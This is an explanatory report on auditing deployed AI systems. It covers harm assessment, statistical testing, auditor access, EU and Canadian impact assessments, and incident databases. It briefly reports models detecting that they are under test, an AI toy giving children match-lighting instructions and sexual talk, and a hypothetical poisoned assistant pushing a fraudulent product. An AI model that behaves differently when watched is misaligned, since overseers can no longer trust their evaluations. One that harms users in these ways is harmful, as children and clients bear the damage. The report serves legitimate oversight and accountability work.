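# Auditing deployed AI systems: assessing harm to affected people and testing the model statistically

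## What does it mean to audit a deployed AI system across its uses?

An audit of an AI system systematically evaluates it against stated claims, expectations or standards. Companies audit their own products, regulators audit the companies they supervise, and journalists and academics audit systems they can access only as ordinary users. Many of the best-known early audits examined programs with one job, such as classifying faces or scoring defendants. A large language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots, can answer a shopper's question about a refund, explain a blood test and rank job applications. The same model may answer the refund question well but rank the applications badly.

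Auditors can examine a model in public use in two main ways. They can study a particular use, find out whom it affects, and document the harm to those people. They can also estimate how often the model fails, using either a fixed set of test questions or samples of real conversations.

### What counts as an audit

The definition above follows *Auditing AI*, a 2026 book by a group of researchers writing as the Marquand House Collective. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) quotes the book's wording and adds that an audit produces information, which someone else still has to act on. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box*, Danaé Metaxa, who co-wrote *Auditing AI*, describes a narrower practice of probing a system and measuring its outputs without direct access to its internals. The book's broader definition suits a system with many uses better because it also covers reading complaint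 files or interviewing the people affected.

An audit needs a stated standard, as shown by the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that some US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool's false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders it marked as high-risk, was higher for Black defendants. The developer answered that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score implied about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, use the case to show how two analyses of the same data can reach opposite conclusions. Each side was right by its own definition of fairness, and more data would not have settled which definition the courts should use.

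### The model and the system around it

A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. A deployed system is the model in real use, together with its interface, its instructions, the data it draws on, its users and the organisation that runs it. Similarly, under the EU AI Act, a model is a component that becomes an AI system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. The distinction matters in practice because regulators want to place different duties on model providers and system providers, as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out.

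An auditor needs to examine the products built on a model as well as the model itself, as the case of a teddy bear called Kumma shows. In November 2025 the US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organisation, published its tests of several AI toys. Kumma, made by the Singapore company FoloToy, told testers how to find and light matches and talked at length about sex. The toy ran on GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, according to the OECD's incident entry *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025). OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) reported that FoloToy suspended sales and that OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies.

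A chatbot's instructions for lighting a match pose no danger to an adult who asks for them, but they may endanger a four-year-old. Some toymakers had plainly tried to allow for this. In the passage that FlowingData (2025) reproduced, PIRG wrote that certain toys had restrictions beyond those of adult chatbots, but that these varied in quality and sometimes broke down entirely. The combination of a general model, weak added restrictions and a very young user created a hazard, which is a condition that can lead to harm. PIRG's researchers talked to the toys themselves, so the test did not document an injury to any child.

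In less striking products too, the harm from a wrong answer depends on who receives it, what they do next, and whether anyone checks it first. A shopper who gets the wrong refund policy can write to the shop, but a debtor who gets the wrong deadline for answering a court claim may lose the case by default. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that teachers who plan lessons with a model use it very differently from software developers, and that an audit of its overall performance therefore needs special care where some tasks are more prone to bad behaviour than others.

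Tests before release cannot settle these matters. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give several reasons. Controlled tests leave out much of what real users do, a model can respond differently to the same input, and some models have detected that they were under test. The report, numbered NIST AI 800-4, draws on three workshops and 87 papers, and its authors sort the monitoring of deployed systems into six categories:

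- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure
- human factors: whether the system is transparent to people and its outputs are good
- security: whether it withstands attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it meets laws and other rules
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing

Harm to affected people is not one of the six categories, and an auditor may find it under almost any of them. Human factors made up a larger share of the issues workshop participants raised than of the published literature, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that researchers have neglected these factors. Participants also complained that metrics differ from one use to the next, which makes a common monitoring tool hard to build.

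### Two methods and where they come from

The NIST categories describe what to look at in an audit. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) offers a useful division of the ways to look. It separates largely qualitative assessments, which examine a system's effect on people in the setting where it operates, from quantitative measures, which put a number on a quality such as fairness or privacy. A harm assessment is a largely qualitative, structured study of who suffers harm in one use, how, how badly and on what evidence. A statistical evaluation is a quantitative estimate, with its uncertainty, of how often a system behaves in a defined way on a set of inputs.

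Rismani and colleagues also borrow terms from safety engineering that show how the two approaches connect. If a bank uses a model to decide on loans, the share of applicants it approves in each group is an *attribute*, an observable property of the system. A *criterion* sets the acceptable range, for example equal approval rates across groups. When the rates drift outside that range, the system is in a hazardous state, and the *harm* occurs when a person goes without a loan they should have had. A statistician works forward from the attribute, while an investigator who begins with refused applicants works back from the harm. Either may fail to link the attribute to the harm. The statistician's risk is greater when the measure covers only one part of the system, because harm can arise from how parts interact even when each part works as designed. Most of the 791 published measures that Rismani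 and colleagues reviewed cover only one part.

Assessing harm and testing a model statistically both involve judgment and counting. Harm assessors count complaints, and statisticians have to decide what qualifies as a failure before they can count failures.

Statistical evaluation developed from two earlier practices. The first is the audit study in social science, in which researchers send employers identical job applications under different names and compare the replies. The second is automated, repeated testing in software engineering, which engineers were organising under the name DevOps by 2008 and later extended to machine learning. Harm assessment developed from environmental impact assessment, in which a developer studies a project's likely effects before building, and from human rights impact assessment, in which assessors identify whose rights a project could infringe.

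These traditions met in the late 2010s, with confusing names for their practices. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the charity DataKind UK tried to clarify the terms in a joint report. *Examining the Black Box* identified four practices behind two terms. Computer scientists tended to use "audit" to mean a *bias audit*, a narrow test of one hypothesis by comparing inputs with outputs. Other people used it to mean a *regulatory inspection*, a broad check of compliance similar to a financial audit. "Impact assessment" could mean a *risk assessment* before a system goes into use or an *impact evaluation* of its effects on people afterwards.

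The report's main example of a bias audit is "Gender Shades", in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran labelled photographs through face-analysis products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. The products misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women most often. When researchers repeated the test about a year later, error rates for that group had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. That is about as large an effect as anyone can expect from an outside audit, and this one asked a single, specific question. But such a narrow audit can miss other problems. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that a system that passes a test for gender bias may still discriminate in some other way.

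In *Assessing AI*, Bogen (2025) found that people still used "audit", "impact assessment" and "evaluation" interchangeably. She proposed classifying inquiries by breadth instead, from open exploration of possible harms to analysis of one harm against a defined metric. She argues that specific findings are better at forcing a company to act, but that auditors who pursue only those will miss harms nobody has yet thought to define. Many harm assessments begin near the open end of her scale, while benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test inputs with a scoring rule, are at the specific end.

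### Access, and who has it

An auditor's access to the system limits what the audit can establish. An auditor with access to *outputs only* sends inputs to the system and studies its responses. Access to *internal records* adds the logs of real conversations, the operator's standing instructions to the model, the documents the system consults and the actions it takes. Access to *model internals* covers the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and its training data.

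*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) calls these levels black-, grey- and white-box, and works through an imaginary case. A financial firm deploys an AI assistant built on another company's model, and the assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can search its logs and replay conversations, but it cannot inspect the model. The model's developer can check whether someone poisoned the training data. A regulator who arrives later has only the harmful outputs, and must infer the cause with much less confidence. If the developer has quietly updated the model in the meantime, the regulator may be unable to reproduce the behaviour.

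*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds another category, "outside-the-box" access, which covers material such as source code and the developer's own test results. For studying harm across uses, records of how a system is used matter more than the debate over model access might suggest. Without logs, an auditor cannot tell from a model's weights that an employer is using the model to screen applicants.

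Some experimental evidence also suggests that deeper access to the model is not always the first thing to ask for. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their depth of access to the audited model, the number of queries they could make, and their size. In one task, the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, across 1,650 small classifiers built for the purpose. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access. In a second task, the auditor had to detect whether a developer had swapped the model's real response for its response to a different input, and deeper access was decisive. The first result is encouraging for outsiders who want to measure disparities, though the classifiers had only five input features and ran on synthetic data.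 Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to logs, which they leave as a possible extension.

An auditor's access tends to depend on who the auditor is. In the scheme of Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's own teams typically see everything, regulators and trusted third parties see part or sometimes all, and academics, campaigners and users see outputs. With a deployed system, a company's own teams may not see everything, because the developer of the model and the deployer, the organisation that puts it to use, may be different companies that each hold part of the evidence. Auditors with more access also tend to be less independent. Diakopoulos would not call a product team's review of its own work an audit; "evaluation" or "assurance" fits better.

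Outsiders who want access to more than a model's outputs generally have to negotiate for it. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access like that of employees. Under the narrower terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and may ask for redactions. Two days before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what such evaluators publish. The METR and Transluce arrangements concern the risks and behaviour of the models themselves, so an auditor who wants to know what happened to debtors or job applicants would also need records from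 the deployers.

### An example with four uses

In this invented case, a company licenses a model from a developer and uses it to run one assistant, which several client organisations offer to their customers or staff. The assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations a month.

| Use | Conversations a month | Share | Who stands to lose from a bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 900,000 | 90% | Shoppers |
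| Debt advice | 60,000 | 6% | People in debt and their households |
| Health questions | 35,000 | 3.5% | Patients and those they care for |
| Screening job applicants | 5,000 | 0.5% | Applicants |

In the first three uses, the person at risk is usually the one typing. In the fourth, a recruiter types and the person at risk is the applicant, who may never learn that the assistant was involved. The company has the logs of all four uses and the developer has the model's weights, but neither knows who later lost a home or missed out on a job. An outsider can query the customer-service version, but perhaps none of the others.

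Customer service dominates any average over all conversations. If the assistant failed in every screening conversation and nowhere else, its overall failure rate would be 0.5%.

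## How is a structured harm assessment carried out?

A harm assessment starts from a single use of a system. In the four-use example, an assessor who studies the 60,000 monthly conversations about debt can set aside the 900,000 about customer service. The assessor has eight things to do:

1. fix the use case
2. map the affected groups, including people who never touch the system
3. list the possible harms
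4. gather evidence
5. judge severity and likelihood
6. trace the causes
7. assign remedies
8. publish the result and let others challenge it

The steps don't always happen in order, because interviews often turn up a group or a harm that nobody had listed. Methods also divide the work differently. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, has five phases. ECNL traces this kind of assessment partly to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should find and address the harm that their products and operations do to people's rights.

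### The use and the people it affects

The assessor defines a use case by writing down what the system is for, who uses it, where, and what happens to its answers. For the debt service, the assessor might write that a chat assistant on a charity's website answers questions about bills, loans and court claims from people in England and Wales, and that no adviser checks the answers. A change to any part of that description can change the harms. For example, an adviser who read each answer first might catch a wrong date, and courts in Scotland follow different procedures.

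The assessor also needs to record what help people would have had without the assistant. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, point out that impact assessors generally compare a project with what would have happened without it. An environmental assessor, for example, estimates how much pollution a river would carry with and without the project. A charity that runs the assistant at night, when its phone line is closed, may do some good even if the answers are patchy. If the charity replaces its advisers with the same assistant, people lose help they had before.

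The people who type the questions are the easiest affected group to identify. Others include partners and children who share the household's money, guarantors (who promised to repay a loan if the borrower could not), and people who would have phoned an adviser but give up when the charity closes its phone line. People whose work goes into the system, such as those who label its training data, may also count as affected.

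Many of these people will not know that an AI system was involved in their trouble. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), lists this lack of awareness among the factors that make harm more likely. Assessors therefore cannot rely on complaints to find these people, and have to reach them through organisations that meet them for other reasons, such as housing charities and law centres.

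### Listing the possible harms

A taxonomy, or classified list of harms, helps the assessor to look beyond the obvious ones. A widely used one comes from Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), who reviewed computing research for *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* and sorted the harms they found into five types:

- **Representational harm:** the system demeans, stereotypes or erases a social group. The debt assistant might assume that a single mother on benefits has spent carelessly.
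- **Allocative harm:** people lose money, opportunities or resources because of how the system distributes them or informs decisions about them. A debtor might miss out on a repayment plan.
- **Quality-of-service harm:** the system works worse for some groups than for others, so they get less from it or must work harder to use it. People who write in a second language might get vaguer answers.
- **Interpersonal harm:** the system damages relations between people, or someone uses it to damage them. It may cost people their privacy, their health or control over their own lives. A saved chat might reveal hidden debts to a violent partner.
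- **Social system harm:** the damage is to society at large, for example to public information, culture, politics or the environment. If many charities relied on the same faulty assistant, false beliefs about debt law could spread.

One event can cause several types of harm. If a woman loses her home after the assistant misunderstands her English, she has suffered both a quality-of-service harm and an allocative harm. Assessors need to avoid counting her twice.

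The choice of taxonomy also affects which harms people notice. *Taking Algorithms to Courts* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on litigation, uses three types of harm. One of them, explanatory harm, has no heading of its own among the five. A person suffers it when they face an important automated decision and cannot find out how it was reached. This can happen to a rejected job applicant even if the rejection was correct.

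### Evidence, severity and likelihood

The assessor then uses evidence to separate the listed harms that have happened from those that people fear. Both belong in the assessment, as long as the assessor labels them clearly.

In England and Wales, a person who receives a court claim for a debt normally has 14 days to respond, or 28 if they first file a form acknowledging the claim. Suppose the assistant tells a woman that she has 28 days but doesn't mention the form. The conversation log shows the wrong answer, which is a hazard. The court's record shows that the lender later won by default because she had not replied. Neither record shows that she relied on the assistant, so the assessor has to interview her or find an adviser's notes from the time. With all three pieces of evidence, the assessor has a documented harm and a plausible account of how it happened. Such complete records are rare,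 and complaint files and incident databases also have gaps.

Assessors commonly judge how bad a harm is by the three tests in the UN Guiding Principles. *Scale* is how grave the harm is for the person who suffers it. *Scope* is how many people suffer it. The third test is whether anyone can restore the person to a position at least as good as before. A harm can count as severe on one test alone, so a grave injury to a few people qualifies.

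The three tests can give different results for the same error. A default judgment is serious, but the woman can ask the court to set it aside, though this takes time and money. If she has already lost her home, a later court order may not get it back. Her children's change of school is even harder to reverse.

Assessors judge likelihood separately from severity. Suppose that 3,000 of the 60,000 monthly debt conversations concern a court claim, that the assistant gives the wrong deadline in 2% of them, and that a quarter of the people it misinforms miss the real deadline as a result. That makes 60 wrong answers and 15 missed deadlines a month. Suppose the assistant also misstates the refund policy in 5% of customer-service conversations, which makes 45,000 wrong answers. The refund problem produces 750 times as many wrong answers, but under the Guiding Principles, a company that cannot deal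 with everything at once should begin with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreparable. The missed deadlines would probably come first, although a company could fix a refund answer the same afternoon. Interviews cannot supply the 2% error rate used here, so it has to come from another source.

For the invented debt service, a first assessment might look like this. The severity ratings are provisional, and evidence could move any of them.

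| Affected group | Possible harm | Where to look for evidence | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People facing a court claim | Judgment by default after a wrong deadline | Conversation logs, court records, advisers' case files | High: the court may set the judgment aside, but the person must apply |
| Partners and children | Loss of the family home | Interviews, eviction records, housing charities | Very high: few people, little chance of full repair |
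| Guarantors | A demand for the whole loan after the borrower enters insolvency on poor advice | Complaints to lenders, case files | High: the guarantor may have to sue to recover the money |
| People with limited English | Vague answers and repeated attempts to get help | Interviews, comparison of conversations by language | Medium, or higher where a deadline is at stake |

Three of the four rows depend at least partly on records that the company running the assistant does not hold, such as court files and complaints to lenders.

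### Causes, remedies and the right to object

After finding a harm, the assessor traces it back through the deployed system. The wrong deadline might have come from the model or from another part of the system. For example, the assistant may have read a guidance page that gave both periods correctly, then left out the condition about the form because the company's standing instructions told it to keep answers under 80 words. An assessor with access to internal records could test this by replaying the conversation without the word limit. It is harder to show that the answer caused the woman to miss the deadline, because many people in debt leave court letters unopened and she might have missed it anyway. The interview should therefore cover what she had planned to do before she asked the assistant.

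Once assessors know each cause, they can identify who can act on it. The company can change the instruction that day. Assessors can easily stop there, but fixing the software does not help the 15 people who missed their deadlines last month. The charity can help those who have already lost by default to apply to the court. It can also search the logs for other people who asked about court claims and contact them while there is time. A good assessment names the person responsible for each job and sets a date.

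Responsibility may not lie with those best placed to prevent the harm. The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that large technology companies have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, which often have fewer resources and know less about the risks, as a small debt charity would. Assessors should therefore check the contracts between the developer, the company and the charity before they assign responsibility.

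The last step is to publish the assessment, but some assessments are never published. Without publication, affected people cannot correct mistakes about their own lives or point out that the assessor overlooked them. Metcalf and colleagues argue that making developers accountable to a regulator is not enough, because the regulator must also be accountable to someone. Under environmental law, members of the public can sue over a poor assessment, and the threat of a lawsuit sets a minimum standard even for projects that nobody challenges.

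People who claim harm from an algorithm have had less success in US courts. In *Newman v. Google*, Black video creators argued that YouTube had restricted their videos because of their race, and the court found no evidence of intentional discrimination. Metcalf and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty in such cases to the lack of documents about how platforms moderate content. They contrast this with the Netherlands, where ride-hailing drivers used European data protection law to make Uber and Ola disclose data on their earnings, work assignments and suspensions. A published assessment could give claimants some of the same information. But it could also identify people, since a neighbour may recognise a family from a few details about a debt and an eviction. Assessors therefore usually need to publish a summary and keep the case files private.

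### Canada's questionnaire and the EU's rights assessment

Governments have turned parts of this procedure into legal duties. Canada did so early, through a 2019 directive from the Treasury Board, which sets rules for the federal administration. Departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they automate all or part of an administrative decision. Officials fill in an online questionnaire about the project, the algorithm, the decision, the data and the likely effects, and each answer is worth points.

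The total, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system on one of four levels. Level I covers brief, reversible effects, and level IV covers irreversible, perpetual ones. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as outside review, and at levels III and IV a human must make the final decision. Officials also score their own safeguards. If these earn at least 80% of the available points, the department deducts 15% from the risk score. A system at 55% would then drop from level III to level II and no longer require a human to make the final decision. The department publishes the result, so outsiders can dispute it.

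Results from the Canadian form are quick to compare across departments, and they carry consequences. But the form counts a grave risk to a small group in the same total as everything else, which is a weakness when assessing harm. It also covers only federal decisions, so it would not apply to a charity's debt assistant, whatever the assistant told people about the courts.

The EU's version is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the AI Act. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. They must carry out the assessment only for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, with an exception for critical infrastructure. According to the text of Article 27 reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the deployer must describe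 the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, the groups likely to be affected, and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also describe human oversight and what it will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain.

No deployer has to do this yet. The Act's original date was 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Deployers must now comply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's notice of 16 November 2026, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The Commission is taking comments on the template until 15 January 2027. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and send the results to the national authority that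 supervises the market.

The duty would cover less of the four-use example than a reader might expect. Screening job applicants is on the high-risk list, but a private employer that provides no public service does not have to carry out an assessment under Article 27. An assistant that only gives debt advice is probably not on the list. A bank that used the same model to decide who gets a loan would have to carry out an assessment.

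Article 27 does not explain how to rate a risk. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a guide for researchers who apply for EU funding, offers one detailed method. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, wrote it for the Commission's research ethics team, and it carries a notice that it is not official EU guidance. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the assessor rates the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, based on how likely the harm is, how many people it could reach, how grave it would be and how hard it would be to repair.

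These criteria closely match the UN tests but add likelihood. Unlike Canada's method, Mantelero's does not convert the ratings into numbers or average them across rights. A very high risk to a family's housing therefore stays very high even if the assistant protects everyone's privacy perfectly. However, two assessors may disagree about what "high" means, and officials have no total score to help them decide which of two systems to inspect first.

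### Workshops with affected people

Officials and consultants can complete either form without meeting anyone the system affects. In a participatory assessment, members of an affected group help identify the harms. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes an assessment that the organisation Queer in AI ran at EurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. Sixteen queer participants split into four groups, and each group examined one kind of system: a mental health chatbot for queer youth, a free chatbot that sells personalised advertising, an automated filter for sexual images, or the labelling of hateful content by low-paid workers.

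The organisers used the 4Cs taxonomy, which researchers first developed for the risks children face online. *Content* harms come from what a system produces, promotes or removes. *Conduct* harms come from behaviour it enables in users and operators. *Contact* harms concern the connections it makes or breaks between people, and *contract* harms concern the terms on which people use it or work for it. Each group had 30 minutes to sort harms under these headings at five stages of the system's life, from defining the problem to evaluation, and to propose changes. The groups then spent ten minutes choosing their main findings before a joint discussion.

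Some of the findings concern issues that testing the model's answers would not reveal. The group assessing the advertising chatbot noted that people who mention debt might see promotions for predatory loans, and that users cannot tell whether a recommendation serves them or an advertiser. The image-filter group objected that nobody outside the company knew who had defined "sexually explicit". Participants discussing the therapy chatbot worried that it might have learned from transcripts in which therapists treated queer identities as an illness. They also thought it may do more good than harm for a young person who has no safe access to an accepting therapist.

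All four groups traced harms to problem definition and data collection, two stages that come before model training. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that the worksheets may have produced this agreement, because they took every group through the same stages with the same guiding questions. The participants had technical backgrounds in AI and came from a single conference. They discussed types of system instead of a particular product, so the workshop documented no harm to a user of any one system. The published account also supports many of the participants' points with earlier studies, which makes it hard to tell what came from their own experience.

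Pranav and colleagues had no non-participatory audit of the same systems to compare with, so they say they cannot show that the workshop found harms a technical audit would miss. They can show only that its findings fit patterns in the literature, and they call the workshop a proof of concept. It is decent evidence that people with no training in auditing can produce a usable list of harms in half an hour.

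Participants who have used the system in their own work can be more specific. In four workshops described in *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 22 public school teachers in Hawaiʻi discussed how they used generative AI and where it had misrepresented Hawaiian culture. In an example from the paper, ChatGPT gave a sanitised account of Captain Cook that left out his attempt to kidnap a ruling chief and the diseases his crew brought. The teachers wanted tools that would trace where a claim came from, because the genealogy of knowledge matters in Hawaiian practice. The workshops were mainly about designing such tools, and Zhao and colleagues caution that the specific harms may not generalise beyond this group of teachers on Oʻahu. That limitation matters less when an assessor is examining a single use of a system.

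### When the measured impact drifts from the harm

Every method described so far turns a person's experience into an entry on a form. Metcalf and colleagues (2021) argue that this step deserves much more suspicion than it usually gets. A harm happens to particular people in their own circumstances, whereas an "impact" is a standard measure that an organisation can record and compare in place of the harm. People with unequal power negotiate which measure to use.

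The clearest example is environmental. Assessors measure the change in a river's pollutants because they have good methods for it. This measurement doesn't capture the illness, spoiled crops and lost enjoyment of the river that people downstream experience. Pollutant levels are connected to these harms, but somebody has to establish the connection and keep checking it.

The debt charity could make the same mistake. Suppose it adopts "share of answers that agree with our fact sheets" as its measure of impact, and the assistant reaches 98%. An answer can agree with the fact sheet and still leave out a form that the reader needed to file. If the company then tunes the assistant to raise the score, the score may rise without reducing the number of people who lose their homes.

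Metcalf and colleagues would keep such measures. They accept that an impact can be both constructed and real, and a regulator could hardly supervise hundreds of systems through life stories alone. They recommend that organisations justify their choice of measures to others, keep each measure as close as possible to the harm, and involve affected communities and several kinds of expert in the choice. In the river case, a chemist can trace a toxin through groundwater, a doctor can explain what it does to the body, and a psychologist can study how exposed children learn. For the debt service, an engineer would need a debt adviser and a housing lawyer to help trace how a wrong date in the chat could lead to an eviction.

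They also require that somebody other than the organisation under assessment be able to judge the account and demand changes. In many human rights assessments, the company commissions the study and then decides which findings to act on. US agencies likewise assess their own effects on privacy and declare those assessments adequate.

The argument rests on the history of impact assessment in other fields and on proposals to apply it to algorithms, so it shows that AI assessments can go wrong, but not how often completed ones do. The remedy also takes time and money, and the people willing to attend meetings may not represent everyone affected.

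Data protection assessments provide some evidence that organisations assessing themselves consider a narrower range of harms than they should. EU law requires organisations to assess high-risk uses of personal data, and these assessments are supposed to cover people's rights in general. Rijo reports that Mantelero's guide, drawing on an analysis of completed assessments, found that organisations paid limited attention to rights other than data protection. They tended to justify their decisions in data protection terms, which hid their reasoning about everything else. A debt charity that worked this way might carefully document how long it keeps the chat logs without ever considering whether the advice in them was right.

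The Digital Omnibus could carry that habit into the new assessments. Under the final text from the Council of the EU (2026), a deployer may copy or refer to parts of its data protection assessment in the one on fundamental rights, where those parts already meet the obligation. This avoids duplicate work and is reasonable for facts such as who uses the system and how often, but it is riskier for the analysis of harm. ECNL warns against reducing the new duty to a checklist, and the Commission plans to offer its template as an automated online tool. Article 27 does not require the person completing the assessment to speak to anyone the system affects.

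## How reliable is the record of documented harms?

An assessor who does not speak to the people affected has to rely on existing records, such as complaints, court papers, regulators' files, news stories, interview notes and public collections of incidents. People make these records when they notice a harm and have a reason to report it. Many harms go unnoticed or give no one a reason to report them, so the gaps in the record are not random.

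### Where the records come from

Complaints are often the first sign of trouble, but they come only from people who noticed a problem, connected it with the system and thought it worth reporting. A woman who loses a court case by default may never connect the loss with a chat she had with the system three weeks earlier.

Court files can be much more detailed, because each side has to produce evidence and can challenge the other's. But many people cannot afford to sue, and a settlement may end the case before a judge establishes what happened. Regulators can demand logs that outsiders would not see, but they may keep their findings private. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the authorities receiving reports of serious incidents under the EU AI Act have no mandate to publish them. Interviews can reveal unreported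 harms, but they depend on people's memories and on whom the interviewer can reach.

Companies report few of the incidents that involve their AI systems. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 incidents to the US securities filings of the companies that had provided or deployed the systems. The companies reported 33 of those incidents, or 1.7%. US law requires the filings to cover risks that matter to investors, which may not include harms to other people.

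Most of what the public knows about harms from AI systems comes from journalists, who favour events that are sudden, dramatic and easy to explain. A chatbot's shocking reply that spreads online will probably enter the record. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No single victim can afford to pursue the matter, no reporter covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model. Reporters can also rarely inspect the systems they write about. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) cites several critics who think press reports contain too little detail for developers to learn how to avoid the same mistake.

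Three public collections gather these scattered reports. Sean McGregor started one of them, the AI Incident Database (AIID), on the model of aviation safety records. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) explains that a product manager can use the database to find past failures and design against them. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether it describes an alleged harm or near harm involving AI. By mid-November 2026, the database had more than 1,800 numbered incidents. Its latest sources included a Japanese city's notice about a bus crash, a New York hospital's letter to patients and an announcement by prosecutors in Taipei.

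The second collection, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), also reviews submissions from the public. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) describes its scope as wider because it accepts controversies as well as incidents. Its entries often include little about what happened after the incident. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) found a public response from the responsible party in 51% of 1,060 AIAAIC incidents, but any form of remedy in only 15%. They caution that organisations may have made changes they never disclosed.

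The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is the most automated of the three and by far the largest, with about 17,600 entries in September 2026, according to the OECD. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups stories about the same event. Language models then sort the groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* states that nobody at the OECD independently verifies the stories. The software adds articles to an event for up to four days, and later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event.

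That four-day limit can badly inflate a count. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

### The study of 1,331 incidents involving children

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, used all three collections to study AI incidents involving children. They took 1,143 incidents from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. Each incident had to involve AI materially, affect at least one person under 18, and include enough detail for the researchers to classify the harm and the failure. They excluded duplicates, speculation without an observed event, and cases where a child's involvement was implausible. They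 included some events in which harm was a credible risk but might not have happened, and flagged these as "worst-case".

Two researchers then read each report and coded it, assigning it labels from a written scheme. Each incident could receive one *internal* harm, which affects a child or a small group, and one *external* harm, which affects the wider population or an institution. It also received one *primary failure mode*, the mechanism closest to the harm.

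One of Jiao and colleagues' worked examples comes from Almendralejo, Spain. In 2023, students at a secondary school there used a commercial "nudification" app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes, which then spread through messaging groups. Jiao and colleagues coded the internal harm as sexualisation, which falls under representation, dignity and social identity. They chose that heading over psychological harm because the injury lay in how others saw the girls, who had never used the app. They coded the external harm as the circulation of toxic content and the failure mode as malicious use. They noted that the app also had no restriction on depicting real minors, but the scheme allows only one failure per incident, so the missing restriction does not appear in the totals. The episode counts as one incident, no matter how many girls the students depicted.

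Across the collection, the most common internal harms were to representation, dignity and identity (475 incidents) and psychological harm (409), followed by loss of autonomy (135), harm to physical health and safety (85) and loss of privacy (75). Six smaller categories accounted for another 40 incidents, and in 112 the reports did not support any internal harm code. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation together accounted for 447 incidents, a third of the total. The most common external harm was toxic content and harmful representation (476), followed by public safety (298).

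The failure modes fall into four families:

| Family of failure | Incidents | Share | Largest failure mode in the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment and organisation | 779 | 59% | Violation of contextual norms (398) |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) |
| Model behaviour | 196 | 15% | Poor robustness or reliability (128) |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% | Leakage of private information |

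A system violates contextual norms when it behaves in a way its setting should have ruled out. Jiao and colleagues cite the example of Snapchat's "My AI", which discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

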